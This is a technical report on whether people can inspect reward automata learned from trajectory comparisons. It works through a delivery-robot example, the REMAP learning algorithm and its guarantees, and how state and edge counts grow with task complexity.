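# Whether people can still inspect learned reward automata as tasks grow complex

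## What a reward automaton is and what inspecting one would have to achieve

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each step it takes in an environment, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces these numbers is called the reward function. A reward automaton is a reward function written as a finite-state machine, a finite set of states connected by arrows, in which the current state represents what the agent has done so far. Engineers can write such a machine by hand, or an algorithm can learn one from trajectory comparisons, in which people judge which of two recorded runs is better or call them equally good. A learned machine may reward the wrong behaviour, so there is reason to inspect it before training an agent on it. Advocates of reward automata hold that people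 can do this because they can draw the machine and read it.

### Why reward can depend on history

The standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, makes the reward depend only on the latest step: the environment state (the full description of the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position on a floor plan), the action, and the next environment state. Such a reward is called Markovian. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) objected in *Rewarding Behaviors* that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time. They noted that adding enough history to the environment state can always make the reward Markovian, but that doing so by hand is often difficult.

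Suppose a robot's task is to fetch coffee (c) and mail (m) and then go to the office (o). A run with the events c m o completes the delivery, but a run with the events o c m does not, because the robot visits the office before it has fetched anything. A reward that scores each event on its own and adds up the scores gives both runs the same total, since they contain the same three events.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved a general result of this kind. It considered three things a designer might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (a trajectory is the sequence of environment states and actions in one run). For each, it found cases that no Markovian reward function captures. Rankings of trajectories matter most here because people supply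 them when they compare runs. Abel and colleagues were still wary of letting reward depend on history without restriction, since the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. A reward automaton avoids this problem by sorting all histories into finitely many classes, one for each of its states.

### Propositions, traces and the machine

The most common kind of reward automaton is the reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it using the example of a small office on a grid. An agent there picks up coffee on one square and mail on another, delivers them on a third, and breaks a decoration whenever it steps on one.

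The machine never reads the grid position. It reads propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current moment such as "coffee picked up". A labelling function $L$ acts as the detector: it takes one step of the environment and returns the set of propositions that are true at that step. Applied along a whole trajectory, it yields a sequence of such sets, the trace. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of propositions and $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ the collection of all its subsets, a reward machine is a tuple

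$$\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$$

in which $U$ is a finite set of machine states, $u_0$ the machine state where every run begins, and $F$ a set of terminal states. The function $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ gives the next machine state, and $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward. (Toro Icarte and colleagues call this version "simple"; in their general version the machine outputs a whole reward function at each step instead of a number.) At every step the labelling function produces a set $\sigma$, the machine in state $u$ pays $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$, and it moves to $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$. An agent that knows both the environment state and the machine state faces a Markovian reward again, so ordinary learning algorithms apply.

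A reward automaton with a single state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can also distinguish histories that differ in a regular pattern, meaning one built from sequence, choice and repetition. It cannot count without bound, so it cannot express a reward that depends on exactly how many times the agent has visited a square if that number has no upper limit.

In a newer definition, from Parac, Nodari and colleagues' *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), each machine has an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure that the agent cannot undo. A trace is a goal trace if it finishes in the accepting state, a dead-end trace if it finishes in the rejecting state, and incomplete if it finishes in neither.

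### The delivery robot

The robot must collect k items in any order, then reach the office, and must never step on a decoration (d). It earns 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. Visiting the office before collecting all the items has no effect. To keep the notation short, we assume that only one proposition is true at a time and omit steps at which nothing happens, so a trace is a string of letters. With k = 2, this is close to a standard test task that *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) calls CoffeeMail. The letters c, m and o follow *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024).

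For k = 2 the automaton has six machine states. Each row below gives the next machine state for each event, and the last column gives the output.

| Machine state | c | m | o | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | coffee | mail | none | failed | 0 |
| coffee | coffee | both | coffee | failed | 0 |
| mail | both | mail | mail | failed | 0 |
| both | both | both | done | failed | 0 |
| done | done | done | done | done | 1 |
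| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | 0 |

On the trace c m o, the machine goes from none to coffee, then to both, then to done, and the output is 1. On c d m o, it goes from none to coffee, then to failed, where it stays through m and o, and the output is 0. Both runs end with the robot in the office, possibly on the same square, and the difference in reward comes entirely from the machine state. Of the 24 entries for the next machine state, fifteen leave the state as it was and nine change it, and a drawing usually shows only the nine that change it.

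This table puts outputs on machine states, so the automaton is a Moore machine, and the value of a trace is the output of the machine state where it ends. A Mealy machine puts outputs on the arrows instead. Here, the arrow from *both* to *done* would output 1 and all others 0. The tuple given earlier describes a Mealy machine. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023), whose algorithm learns Moore machines from comparisons, notes that either form can be converted into the other, though the number of machine states may change. Toro Icarte and colleagues remark that the Mealy form sometimes needs fewer, as it does for the robot. With the 1 on an arrow, *done* and *failed* both output only 0 from then on, so they can merge into a single end state, which reduces the number of machine states from six to five.

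Merging states leaves fewer of them to check, but it can make outcomes harder to tell apart. In the coffee-delivery machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues, delivering the coffee and breaking a decoration lead to the same terminal state, and only the reward on the arrow distinguishes success from failure. Because some notations merge states and others don't, state counts from papers with different notations are not directly comparable. The rest of this report uses the six-state form of the delivery robot's machine.

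### What advocates claim

Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2023) make the strongest claim in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*. They learn an automaton that accepts a trace when the agent has completed the task, and they call it an interpretable encoding, "so a human can verify that the agent's learnt tasks have no misspecifications". In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022) make the more modest claim that learning minimal machines, those with the fewest states among all that agree with the data, "contributes to the interpretability" of problems whose reward structure is unclear. Milder versions are common. *FORM* (2025), for example, credits reward machines with "expressive and interpretable specifications" without elaborating.

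Reward automata are usually contrasted with neural networks trained on the same kind of human judgment. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) argue that someone should validate a learned reward before deployment because it may fail to represent what its users prefer. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) object that the opacity of neural networks hinders this validation.

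*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) suggests that the most direct way of reading a network can be a poor guide to which components matter. It examined two open reward models of about eight billion parameters each, of the sort used to train chatbots. The final score in such a model is an exact sum of contributions from its internal components. Nadaf calculated these contributions for roughly 695 pairs of answers per model, then swapped components' activations between the better and the worse answer and measured how far the score moved. If the contributions were a good guide, ranking components by contribution and by the effect of swapping would give similar results. The average rank correlation was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, so components with larger contributions tended, if anything, to matter slightly less when swapped. Other tools may do better, and the study covered only two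 models. Nadaf describes this kind of internal evaluation of reward models as "almost non-existent".

Automata are not the only readable alternative to neural networks. Bewley and colleagues learn reward functions as decision trees with about 20 leaves, which they consider small enough to understand as a whole. Their trees score each step by its features and add up the scores. Unless the features already record which items the robot holds, such a tree has the same trouble with c m o and o c m as any other step-by-step reward. The promised advantage of an automaton is therefore that it can handle history and still be readable.

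### Four conditions

An inspector who approves the six-state machine has verified something only if four conditions hold: the automaton is small enough to read, it is the one the data support, the inspector understands it correctly, and the errors that matter are visible in it. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

Size is the condition that authors mention most. *ARM-FM* (2025) prints instructions for a critic of candidate reward machines, which begin with compactness and ask for the fewest possible states and transitions. The delivery robot's automaton is easy to inspect with two items, but it grows with k. Corazza and colleagues warn that when rewards are noisy, existing learners either find no machine that fits or return one that "explodes in size". Nobody seems to have settled how large is too large. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at what researchers mean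 when they call formal specifications interpretable. They found that researchers mostly mean that the symbols have defined meanings and sometimes also that the whole specification is not too big, without stating what counts as too big.

Even a small automaton may be only one of several that fit the evidence. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that many machines can encode the same reward function, differing only on traces that the environment never permits. Suppose the mail room lies behind the coffee machine, so that no run ever begins with m. A learner could then send the robot from none to failed on m, and every run in that building would still get the right score. In a building with another floor plan, the same machine would penalize a robot for fetching the mail first. Gaps in the data are worse. If no recorded run contains a step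 onto a decoration with both items in hand, a machine can ignore d in the state both and still agree with every observation. An agent trained on that machine can trample decorations without penalty on the last stretch to the office. A learner may happen to return the correct machine, and the reader will rightly find it sensible. But that result depends partly on how the algorithm breaks ties, which the reader cannot see from the machine alone.

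Correct understanding is the condition that advocates have tested least. Siu and colleagues collected 25 papers claiming that people can interpret specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. None of the 25 had tested the specifications on anyone but their own authors. Automata are a different notation and may be easier, though mistakes can occur even with small ones. Corazza and colleagues illustrate their paper with a five-state machine for a mining robot. Their text gives the reward as 1 for bringing gold to market and 1.1 for platinum, but a few lines later they run the machine on a trace with platinum and it outputs 1. Their figure also draws the arrow for falling into a trap from only one machine state and leaves the rest to the caption, which sensibly avoids clutter but leaves most of the safety rule out of the picture.

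Finally, inspecting an automaton can reveal only errors in the automaton itself. Abate and colleagues write that theirs "reveals the full task specification", but this is true only of what the propositions cover. If nobody defined a proposition for spilled coffee, no machine state or arrow can concern spilled coffee. The automaton doesn't show the labelling function either. If the detector for d misses potted plants below a certain height, all 24 entries in the table are still right, but the robot still receives its reward of 1 after running over a small potted plant. According to Parac and colleagues, detection errors during learning also lead to incorrect machines. When they made the coffee and mail sensors on CoffeeMail only 90 or 80 per cent accurate, agents did badly if they relied on a learner that treated every detection as correct, although the same method had worked well with perfect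 sensors.

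## Learning an automaton from comparisons, and what the learner guarantees

An inspector who knows how a learner built an automaton has a better idea of which mistakes to look for. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) introduced REMAP (Reward Machine Acquisition from Preferences), an algorithm that builds a reward automaton mainly from comparisons, in *Learning Reward Machines through Preference Queries over Sequences*, which they later revised and retitled *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*. REMAP chooses the traces itself and asks a teacher, who could be a person or a program, about them. They prove that REMAP finds the right automaton, with no more machine states than necessary. The proofs assume that the teacher never makes a mistake and can always tell when a proposed automaton is wrong, which would be hard for a person.

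### From $L^*$ to REMAP

REMAP modifies $L^*$, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. $L^*$ learns automata with two outputs by making two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, it requests the value of one trace. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms that the automaton is correct or supplies a counterexample, a trace that the automaton scores wrongly.

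$L^*$ records the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for the beginning of a trace, each column for a continuation, and each entry is the value of the two joined together. Two beginnings that lead to the same machine state must have the same value whatever follows, so $L^*$ treats beginnings with identical rows as one machine state. Before building an automaton from the table, it checks that the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if every beginning, extended by one event, has a row that already belongs to a machine state, so that every arrow leads to a state. It is consistent if two beginnings with identical rows still have identical rows after the same event, so that no arrow leads to two states. If either check fails, $L^*$ adds a row or a column and queries the missing values.

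REMAP replaces membership queries with preference queries, which ask which of two traces is better or whether they are equally good. The answers contain no numbers, so the table holds variables instead. One round goes as follows:

1. REMAP gives each new trace a variable and puts the traces in order by asking for comparisons. It sorts the new traces with randomized quicksort, then merges them into the list it has already sorted.
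2. Wherever the teacher called two traces equal, REMAP puts their variables into one class and uses a single representative for the whole class. This step is called unification, and without it REMAP could not tell whether two rows are identical.
3. It tests whether the table is closed and consistent, and extends the table until it passes.
4. A constraint solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, assigns an output to each representative. It may use only outputs from a finite list that the learner and the teacher share from the start.
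5. REMAP submits the resulting automaton as an equivalence query. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample together with its correct value. REMAP adds that trace and all its beginnings as rows and starts another round.

### Three rounds with one item

Suppose the delivery robot fetches only coffee. The right automaton then has four machine states (none, coffee, done and failed) and reacts to three events, c, o and d.

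REMAP starts with the empty trace as its only row and compares it with c, o and d. None of these completes the delivery, so the teacher calls all four equal and they share one variable. The table passes both tests and yields an automaton with a single machine state. Nothing yet determines that state's output, so the solver assigns an arbitrary value, say 0. The teacher answers with the counterexample c o, whose value is 1.

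In the second round the teacher prefers c o to the empty trace, which gives two representatives, a lower one x and a higher one y. The table now fails the consistency test because the empty trace and c have the same row, but adding o gives x after the empty trace and y after c. REMAP adds a column for the continuation o, the table passes, and the new automaton has the machine states none, coffee and done. This automaton agrees with every answer so far, but the trace d still has the same row as the empty trace. A robot that steps on a decoration therefore goes back to none and can still fetch coffee, deliver it and collect the full reward.

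The shortest counterexample is d c o, with value 0. Suppose the teacher finds it. The traces d and d c become rows, and REMAP discovers that d and the empty trace behave differently once c follows. It adds a column for the continuation c o, and the table separates all four machine states:

| Beginning | Nothing follows | o follows | c o follows | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | x | x | y | none |
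| c | x | y | y | coffee |
| c o | y | y | y | done |
| d | x | x | x | failed |

Each remaining row repeats one of these, and the teacher accepts the automaton. By then the table covers 45 different traces, some as long and odd as d c o d c o. The automaton includes the rule against breaking decorations only because the teacher noticed in round two that it was missing.

### What the proofs promise

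Hsiung and colleagues prove that each automaton REMAP proposes has the fewest machine states of any Moore machine that agrees with the answers so far. They also prove that every counterexample forces progress: the next proposal has more machine states, or REMAP learns the exact value of another representative, or both. Neither can go on for ever. If the right automaton has $n$ machine states and $|\Sigma^O|$ possible outputs, REMAP needs at most

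$$n + |\Sigma^O| - 1$$

equivalence queries. The one-item example could have taken five and took three. The number of preference queries is

$$O\big(mn^2 \ln(mn^2)\big),$$

where $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample. The $O$ hides a constant factor, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the worst case.

A lower limit is easier to work out. The table needs at least one row for every machine state, it must also contain each of those rows extended by every possible event, and no trace can take its place in the order without at least one comparison. The delivery robot's automaton has one machine state for each set of items the robot may have collected, plus done and failed, which makes 6 for two items and 1,026 for ten. With $m$ set to $k+2$, enough for a trace that hits a decoration and then does the whole job, the figures are:

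| | Two items | Ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Machine states | 6 | 1,026 |
| Equivalence queries, at most | 7 | 1,027 |
| Comparisons, at least | 24 | 12,312 |
| $mn^2\ln(mn^2)$ | about 720 | about 207 million |

At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need between four minutes and two hours to teach the two-item automaton. The ten-item automaton would take at least 34 hours and, by the worst-case formula, up to 65 years. These figures assume, for simplicity, that only one proposition is true at a time. If any combination of the twelve propositions could occur, there would be 4,096 possible events, and the lower limit would rise to 4.2 million comparisons.

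An exact equivalence query is a further difficulty, since nobody can check an automaton against infinitely many traces one by one. REMAP therefore has a second version, in which the teacher tests the automaton on random traces and accepts it if none reveals an error. This version is probably approximately correct, a standard term for a guarantee with two tolerances. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final automaton gives the wrong value to at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of traces. For this to hold, the teacher must test at least

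$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

traces at the $i$-th equivalence query. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent and $\delta$ at 5 per cent, that means 369 traces for the first query and 4,041 over all seven queries that the two-item automaton might need. Over 1,027 queries it comes to about 37 million.

The guarantee covers only traces drawn from the same distribution as the tests. In their experiments, Hsiung and colleagues drew traces with an average length of five and chose each event uniformly at random. Only one in 4,004 such traces would complete a ten-item delivery. A one-state automaton that always outputs 0 would therefore be wrong on about 0.025 per cent of traces, far inside the 1 per cent tolerance. There is about a 91 per cent chance that all 369 random traces in the first equivalence query would agree with it. REMAP would then stop and return an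 automaton that never gives a reward, and the guarantee would still hold.

Random tests are even less likely to catch subtler mistakes. If a ten-item automaton is correct except that it ignores decorations once the robot has every item, about one random trace in 16,000 would expose the mistake. A teacher can catch such mistakes much more often by drawing tests from runs that get far into the task, but this requires someone to know which runs do.

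### Experiments with simulated teachers

Hsiung and colleagues ran REMAP 100 times on each of 14 tasks, four in OfficeWorld (the small office with coffee, mail and decorations) and ten in CraftWorld, another grid world common in reward machine research. The teacher was always a program that held the right automaton and answered each question by running it. REMAP learned the right automaton every time when equivalence queries were exact. When the teacher checked equivalence with random tests instead, REMAP's success rate approached 100 per cent as the number of traces tested per query increased.

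A learned automaton counted as a success if it gave the right value to every trace in a large test set. These sets held about 35,000 traces for the simpler tasks and between 1.4 and 24.6 million for six of the CraftWorld tasks. They combined random traces with traces built by following the arrows of the right automaton, so they reached its later machine states. Hsiung and colleagues also trained agents on the learned automata. As the teacher tested more traces, the gap in reward between these agents and agents trained on the right automata shrank to zero.

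Hsiung and colleagues first had to repair some of the correct automata. In six of the ten CraftWorld tasks, the existing reward machine was ambiguous because two arrows could apply when two propositions became true together, so they added states to it. People had written those machines by hand, so the ambiguity is a small piece of evidence that a reader can easily miss this kind of flaw.

Hsiung and colleagues describe REMAP as scaling "to large automata". The only sizes they give as numbers are 3, 5, 8, 11 and 14 machine states, all for automata that represent simple text patterns over a two-letter alphabet. They show the reward machines' sizes only on plots. The delivery robot's automaton has 10 machine states with three items and 18 with four, so 14 falls between them. An automaton of that size is large enough to show that the algorithm works, but it is much smaller than the ten-item robot's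 automaton.

Using comparisons in place of exact values did not require many more queries. When the equivalence queries were exact, the number of comparisons closely followed $0.2114\,N\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of different traces in the table. For 1,000 traces that is about 1,460 comparisons, against 1,000 membership queries for $L^*$. The first version of REMAP compared every pair, which would have taken 499,500 comparisons. With random testing, the number of comparisons was considerably higher but still grew in proportion to $N \ln N$.

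### Putting a person in the teacher's place

People sometimes give wrong answers. The one-item example needs at least 44 comparisons, and someone who is right 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has a 41 per cent chance of getting all 44 right. Sorting makes errors harder to catch because it reduces the number of questions by inferring that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. REMAP may therefore never ask the question that would have exposed a mistake. If answers contradict each other, the solver may find no numbers that satisfy them all. Hsiung and colleagues guarantee a solution only for consistent preferences and list handling inconsistency as future work.

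People may also compare traces by different criteria than the simulated teacher, which considers only the output of the machine state where each trace ends. The teacher rates traces c and d as equally good because neither delivery is complete, but a person would probably prefer the robot that is holding coffee to the one that has just broken something. REMAP would then require the two traces to have different outputs. If the person also prefers c to doing nothing and a finished delivery to c, REMAP needs at least three outputs, although the task has only two. The solver fails if the list of allowed outputs contains only 0 and 1. With a longer list, REMAP can learn an automaton that rewards the robot for holding coffee, which differs from the task's reward and may train different behaviour.

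Hsiung and colleagues justify preference queries partly by citing evidence that people are better at comparing than at assigning absolute rewards, yet their proofs assume a teacher who supplies the exact value of every counterexample. This assumption is harmless with two possible outputs, because if 1 is wrong, 0 must be right. But if there are ten, a teacher who can say only "wrong" eliminates one possibility at a time.

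The hardest demand on a person is the equivalence query. In round two of the example, they would have to look at a three-state automaton and notice that the arrow for d wrongly leads from coffee back to none. Advocates of reward automata hope people can do this kind of inspection after learning has finished, but the exact guarantee assumes they can do it during learning, up to 1,027 times for the ten-item robot. If the person misses the error, REMAP returns an automaton that is minimal and agrees with every comparison, but lets the robot recover after breaking a decoration.

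### Other ways to interpret a comparison

Reward learning more often assumes that people compare the total reward of two runs. Those comparisons differ from the REMAP teacher's even in the one-item delivery. The automaton outputs 1 for as long as it stays in done, so c o has a total of 1 and c o c has a total of 2, but the teacher rates them equal.

Comparing totals also makes learning harder. Suppose one run has earned 5 so far and another 3. If one more step takes them to 7 and 4, the first run's last step was worth more (2 against 1). If it takes them to 6 and 5, the second run's last step was worth more. In both cases, the first run is ahead before and after the step and both runs gain from it, so these comparisons cannot show which step was worth more. REMAP's unification step requires knowing which outputs are equal, and comparisons of totals cannot always determine that.

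Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas (2024), in *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories*, deal with this using a search algorithm called Quintic. It guesses which undecided outputs are equal, favouring guesses that make as many equal as possible, and backtracks when a guess fails. It can compare traces by total reward, by discounted total (later rewards count for less), by product or by final output. Quintic learned all 25 automata in their tests, again from simulated teachers that made no errors. On average it asked at least as many preference queries as REMAP, and except on trivial automata it also needed more solver time, especially for discounted totals and products.

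Runs could also be compared by regret, meaning how far a run's choices fell short of the best ones available, but Quintic does not offer this. Suppose two robots have both picked up coffee, and one is now heading for the office while the other is wandering away from it. Neither has triggered another event, so both runs have the trace c, and any automaton that reads only the trace must give them the same value. A person who judges by regret would prefer the first robot. If the learner interprets that preference as meaning that the first run has a higher value, no reward automaton over these propositions can fit it.

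Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, assume less about each comparison. They learn an automaton that separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones, and they assume only that nobody prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one. A preference for c over d fits this assumption, since both can be unacceptable. However, each answer reveals less, because it rules out only those automata that accept the worse trace and reject the better one.

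To make up for this, Shah and colleagues also use membership queries. These are more informative, but the paper cites earlier studies in which people answered them relatively badly. The user sets a penalty for each kind of question, and the algorithm weighs it against how many candidate automata the answer is likely to eliminate. The teacher may call two traces incomparable, and the algorithm can set aside a limited number of contradictory answers. These rules suit human teachers much better than REMAP's do. However, Shah and colleagues need equivalence queries for a full guarantee when the number of states has no known limit, and they concede that such queries are often impractical.

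A few learners depart further from this pattern. *PALS* (Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues) lets the source of preferences change as questions accumulate, though its automata describe how to play a game rather than what to reward. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the reward machine from an agent's trajectories and policy, without comparisons.

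The comparisons may already have been collected, with nobody available to answer further questions. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, study this case and also allow traces to be incomparable. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any automaton with at most a given number of machine states fits the comparisons, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their algorithm starts with a separate machine state for every beginning of every trace and merges machine states as long as the result still fits the comparisons.

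The learner is guaranteed to find the minimal automaton only if the comparisons form what Rahmani and Fu call a characteristic sample. Such a sample uses every arrow of the correct automaton and contains enough evidence to tell every two machine states apart. For the two-item robot, it would have to include sequences like c m o and c m d o and imply that the first is better. That preference rules out any automaton that ignores decorations once the robot has both items.

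## Measuring how the automaton grows with the task

An automaton's size can be measured by the number of machine states, the number of edges (arrows between different states) and the length of the conditions on the edges. A condition may be a single letter such as c or a formula such as "coffee, but no mail and no decoration", which takes longer to read.

An automaton can be small by one measure and large by another. REMAP, for example, minimizes only the number of machine states. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* defines a minimal reward machine more strictly, as one with the fewest machine states and the fewest edges between different machine states. Neither definition limits the length of the formulas.

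### Counting the delivery robot's states and edges

With k items in any order, there are $2^k$ combinations of items that the robot may have in hand. Adding done and failed gives

$$2^k + 2 \text{ machine states.}$$

No smaller automaton works, because each combination needs its own machine state. Suppose that, of two different combinations, only the first includes coffee. If the robot then collects everything the first combination lacks and goes to the office, it completes the delivery in the first case but not in the second, where the coffee is still missing. An automaton with one machine state for both combinations would give both runs the same output, so no learner can merge them without making a mistake.

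Most edges are pickups. Any given item is missing from half of the combinations, and each of those has an edge for picking it up, so the k items account for $k \cdot 2^{k-1}$ edges. Every combination also has an edge to failed, for stepping on a decoration, and one last edge leads from the full set to done. That makes

$$k \cdot 2^{k-1} + 2^k + 1 \text{ edges.}$$

Now suppose the robot must collect the items in a fixed order, and an item it picks up too early doesn't count. The automaton then only has to record how many items the robot has collected, from 0 to k. It needs k + 3 machine states and 2k + 2 edges.

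| | Two items | Five items | Ten items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine states, any order | 6 | 34 | 1,026 |
| Edges, any order | 9 | 113 | 6,145 |
| Table entries, any order | 24 | 238 | 12,312 |
| Machine states, fixed order | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Edges, fixed order | 6 | 12 | 22 |

The number of edges grows faster than the number of machine states. The automaton has 1.5 edges per machine state with two items and six with ten, so counting only machine states understates how much harder the larger automaton is to read. At five seconds per edge, an inspector would need 45 seconds for the two-item automaton and about eight and a half hours for the ten-item one. If the ten items had a fixed order, inspection would take less than two minutes.

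Even the number of edges understates the inspector's work, because a mistake can be a missing edge. If the automaton ignores decorations once the robot has every item, the drawing has no arrow from that machine state to failed. To be sure of noticing this, the inspector has to consider every event in every machine state, including events that change nothing. The third row of the table counts these pairs of state and event, and checking them all for the ten-item automaton would take 17 hours at the same speed.

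Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, describe the same exponential growth in a task where an agent delivers boxes, and they call writing such machines by hand "tedious and error-prone". They also note that an agent may have to explore up to $N!$ orders to find the best one, which is about 3.6 million for ten items. The automaton doesn't need to record the order in which items were collected, since it doesn't affect what remains to be done. Tracking progress on ten items takes 1,024 machine states, but recording the order as well would take 9,864,101. Automatic generation can produce such duplicate states. The ordinary reward machine that Levina and colleagues generate for two boxes has separate machine states for the two orders, which they merge in a later step.

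### Which features of a task cause growth

Most tasks fall somewhere between a completely free order and a completely fixed one. Suppose a task consists of several sequences, each with a fixed order inside it, but the agent can switch between them at will. A sequence of $a$ steps can be at any of $a+1$ stages, and the automaton must track all the sequences at once. The number of machine states it needs for progress is therefore

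$$(a_1+1)(a_2+1)\cdots(a_m+1).$$

A ten-step task needs 11 machine states if the steps form one sequence, 36 if they form two sequences of five, 243 if they form five sequences of two, and 1,024 if all ten steps are independent. Adding a few constraints on the order of the steps can make an unreadable automaton fairly small.

Learned automata agree with this formula. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that makes objects by visiting materials and workshops in a grid world. To make shears, it needs iron and wood in either order and then a workbench. Iron and wood give 2 × 2 combinations, and the finished state brings the total to five, which is the size they report. To make a bed, it needs wood and then a toolshed, with grass at any time before the workbench, so the total is 3 × 2 + 1 =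 7, again as reported. (These tasks cannot fail, so the automata have no rejecting state.)

The same paper isolates the effect of order with two tasks in WaterWorld, a simulated box of moving coloured balls. In both, the agent has to touch red, green and blue. The minimal automaton has four machine states if the order is fixed and six if blue can come at any time. The learner took an average of 129.5 seconds to learn the larger automaton, compared with 3.7 seconds for the smaller one.

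Counting is a second cause of growth. If the robot needs three cups of coffee, the automaton has to distinguish four stages for coffee instead of two. The extra stages add little on their own, but they multiply with those of every other item. Collecting three each of ten different items would need $4^{10}$, or about a million, machine states. But ten interchangeable parcels need only a count from 0 to 10, and the whole automaton has 13 machine states, the same number as for a fixed order. This works as long as each parcel disappears once the robot has taken it. Otherwise the robot could visit the same parcel ten times, and the automaton would have to record which ones it had visited.

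The third cause is an exception that matters later. If stepping on a decoration ends the run, it adds only one machine state, failed, plus an edge to it from every stage of progress. If it instead halves the reward for the delivery but lets the robot carry on, the automaton has to record the accident until the end, so it needs two copies of every combination of items and two finished states, one for each reward. The total rises from 6 to 10 machine states with two items and from 1,026 to 2,050 with ten. Each further accident that the automaton has to track separately roughly doubles the number again. Rules of this kind are common in ordinary instructions ("if you break something, report it when you get back") and sound no more complicated than a ban.

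### Why a one-sentence task can need a huge automaton

In temporal logic, the delivery robot's instructions need one clause per item ("at some point coffee, and later the office", "at some point mail, and later the office", and so on), plus one to rule out decorations. Ten items therefore take eleven clauses, while the automaton for the same task has 1,026 states. The formula is shorter because it leaves the possible combinations of items implicit, whereas the automaton needs a separate state for each.

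The worst case is much worse. *From LTL to COCOA without Detours* (2024) concerns linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard version for statements about a single run. It describes a family of formulas whose length grows only in proportion to a number $n$, but whose automata need at least

$$2^{2^n}$$

states. That is 16 for $n = 2$, 256 for $n = 3$, 65,536 for $n = 4$ and more than four billion for $n = 5$.

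To see where the second exponent comes from, suppose a robot passes a series of doors, each displaying a code of $n$ binary digits, and at the end must enter any code it has seen. The automaton must keep track of which codes have appeared, because the robot might enter any of them. The $2^n$ possible codes form $2^{2^n}$ possible sets, so with five digits there are 32 codes and about 4.3 billion sets. The instruction hardly changes as the codes get longer, since it only has to state that the final code matches an earlier one in every digit.

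These results are about runs that never end. For runs that end, *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives an upper limit that is also doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Software can keep the automata smaller in many practical cases. For instance, *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) presents a translation that allows minimization at every intermediate step, though the worst case remains doubly exponential. Minimization removes only redundant states, so it cannot remove the states that track the 1,024 combinations of ten items. A one-sentence task description is therefore weak evidence that the automaton will fit on a page.

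### How notation changes the count

The number of edges in a reward automaton depends on how they are labelled. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from WaterWorld in which the agent must touch red and then green. If the labels are formulas, the machine needs two edges, "red" and "green". Some learners instead label each edge with the exact set of propositions that are true at that step. The agent can touch balls of several colours at once, so six colours allow 64 different sets. Red is in 32 of these sets and green is in 32, so 32 edges replace each of the original two and the machine needs 64. Three learners that label edges this way did poorly in WaterWorld.

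The delivery robot has avoided this problem because only one proposition has been true at a time. Suppose now that any combination can be true in the same step. The robot can then pick up more than one item at once, a decoration always means failure, and a visit to the office counts only if the robot had every item before that step. The machine has the same states but more edges, because the robot can now go straight from having no items to having both.

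With formulas, the automaton has $3^k + 1$ edges. At each pickup, the robot already had a given item, has just picked it up, or still lacks it. That gives $3^k$ combinations across the items, but $2^k$ of them involve no pickup, leaving $3^k - 2^k$ pickup edges. The other edges are the $2^k$ for decorations and the one for the office.

| | Two items | Five items | Ten items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine states | 6 | 34 | 1,026 |
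| Edges with formulas | 10 | 244 | 59,050 |
| Edges with sets of propositions | 50 | 3,642 | about 4.1 million |
| Propositions in all formulas together | 19 | 975 | 447,591 |

The last row measures the length of the formulas. The edge from `none` to `coffee` needs the formula $c \land \lnot m \land \lnot d$, because mail in the same step would lead to `both` and a decoration would lead to `failed`. With ten items, every pickup edge from `none` has a formula with eleven propositions, most of them negated. This automaton has the same number of states as the simpler one, which has 6,145 edges with a single letter on each, so the state count alone doesn't show the difference.

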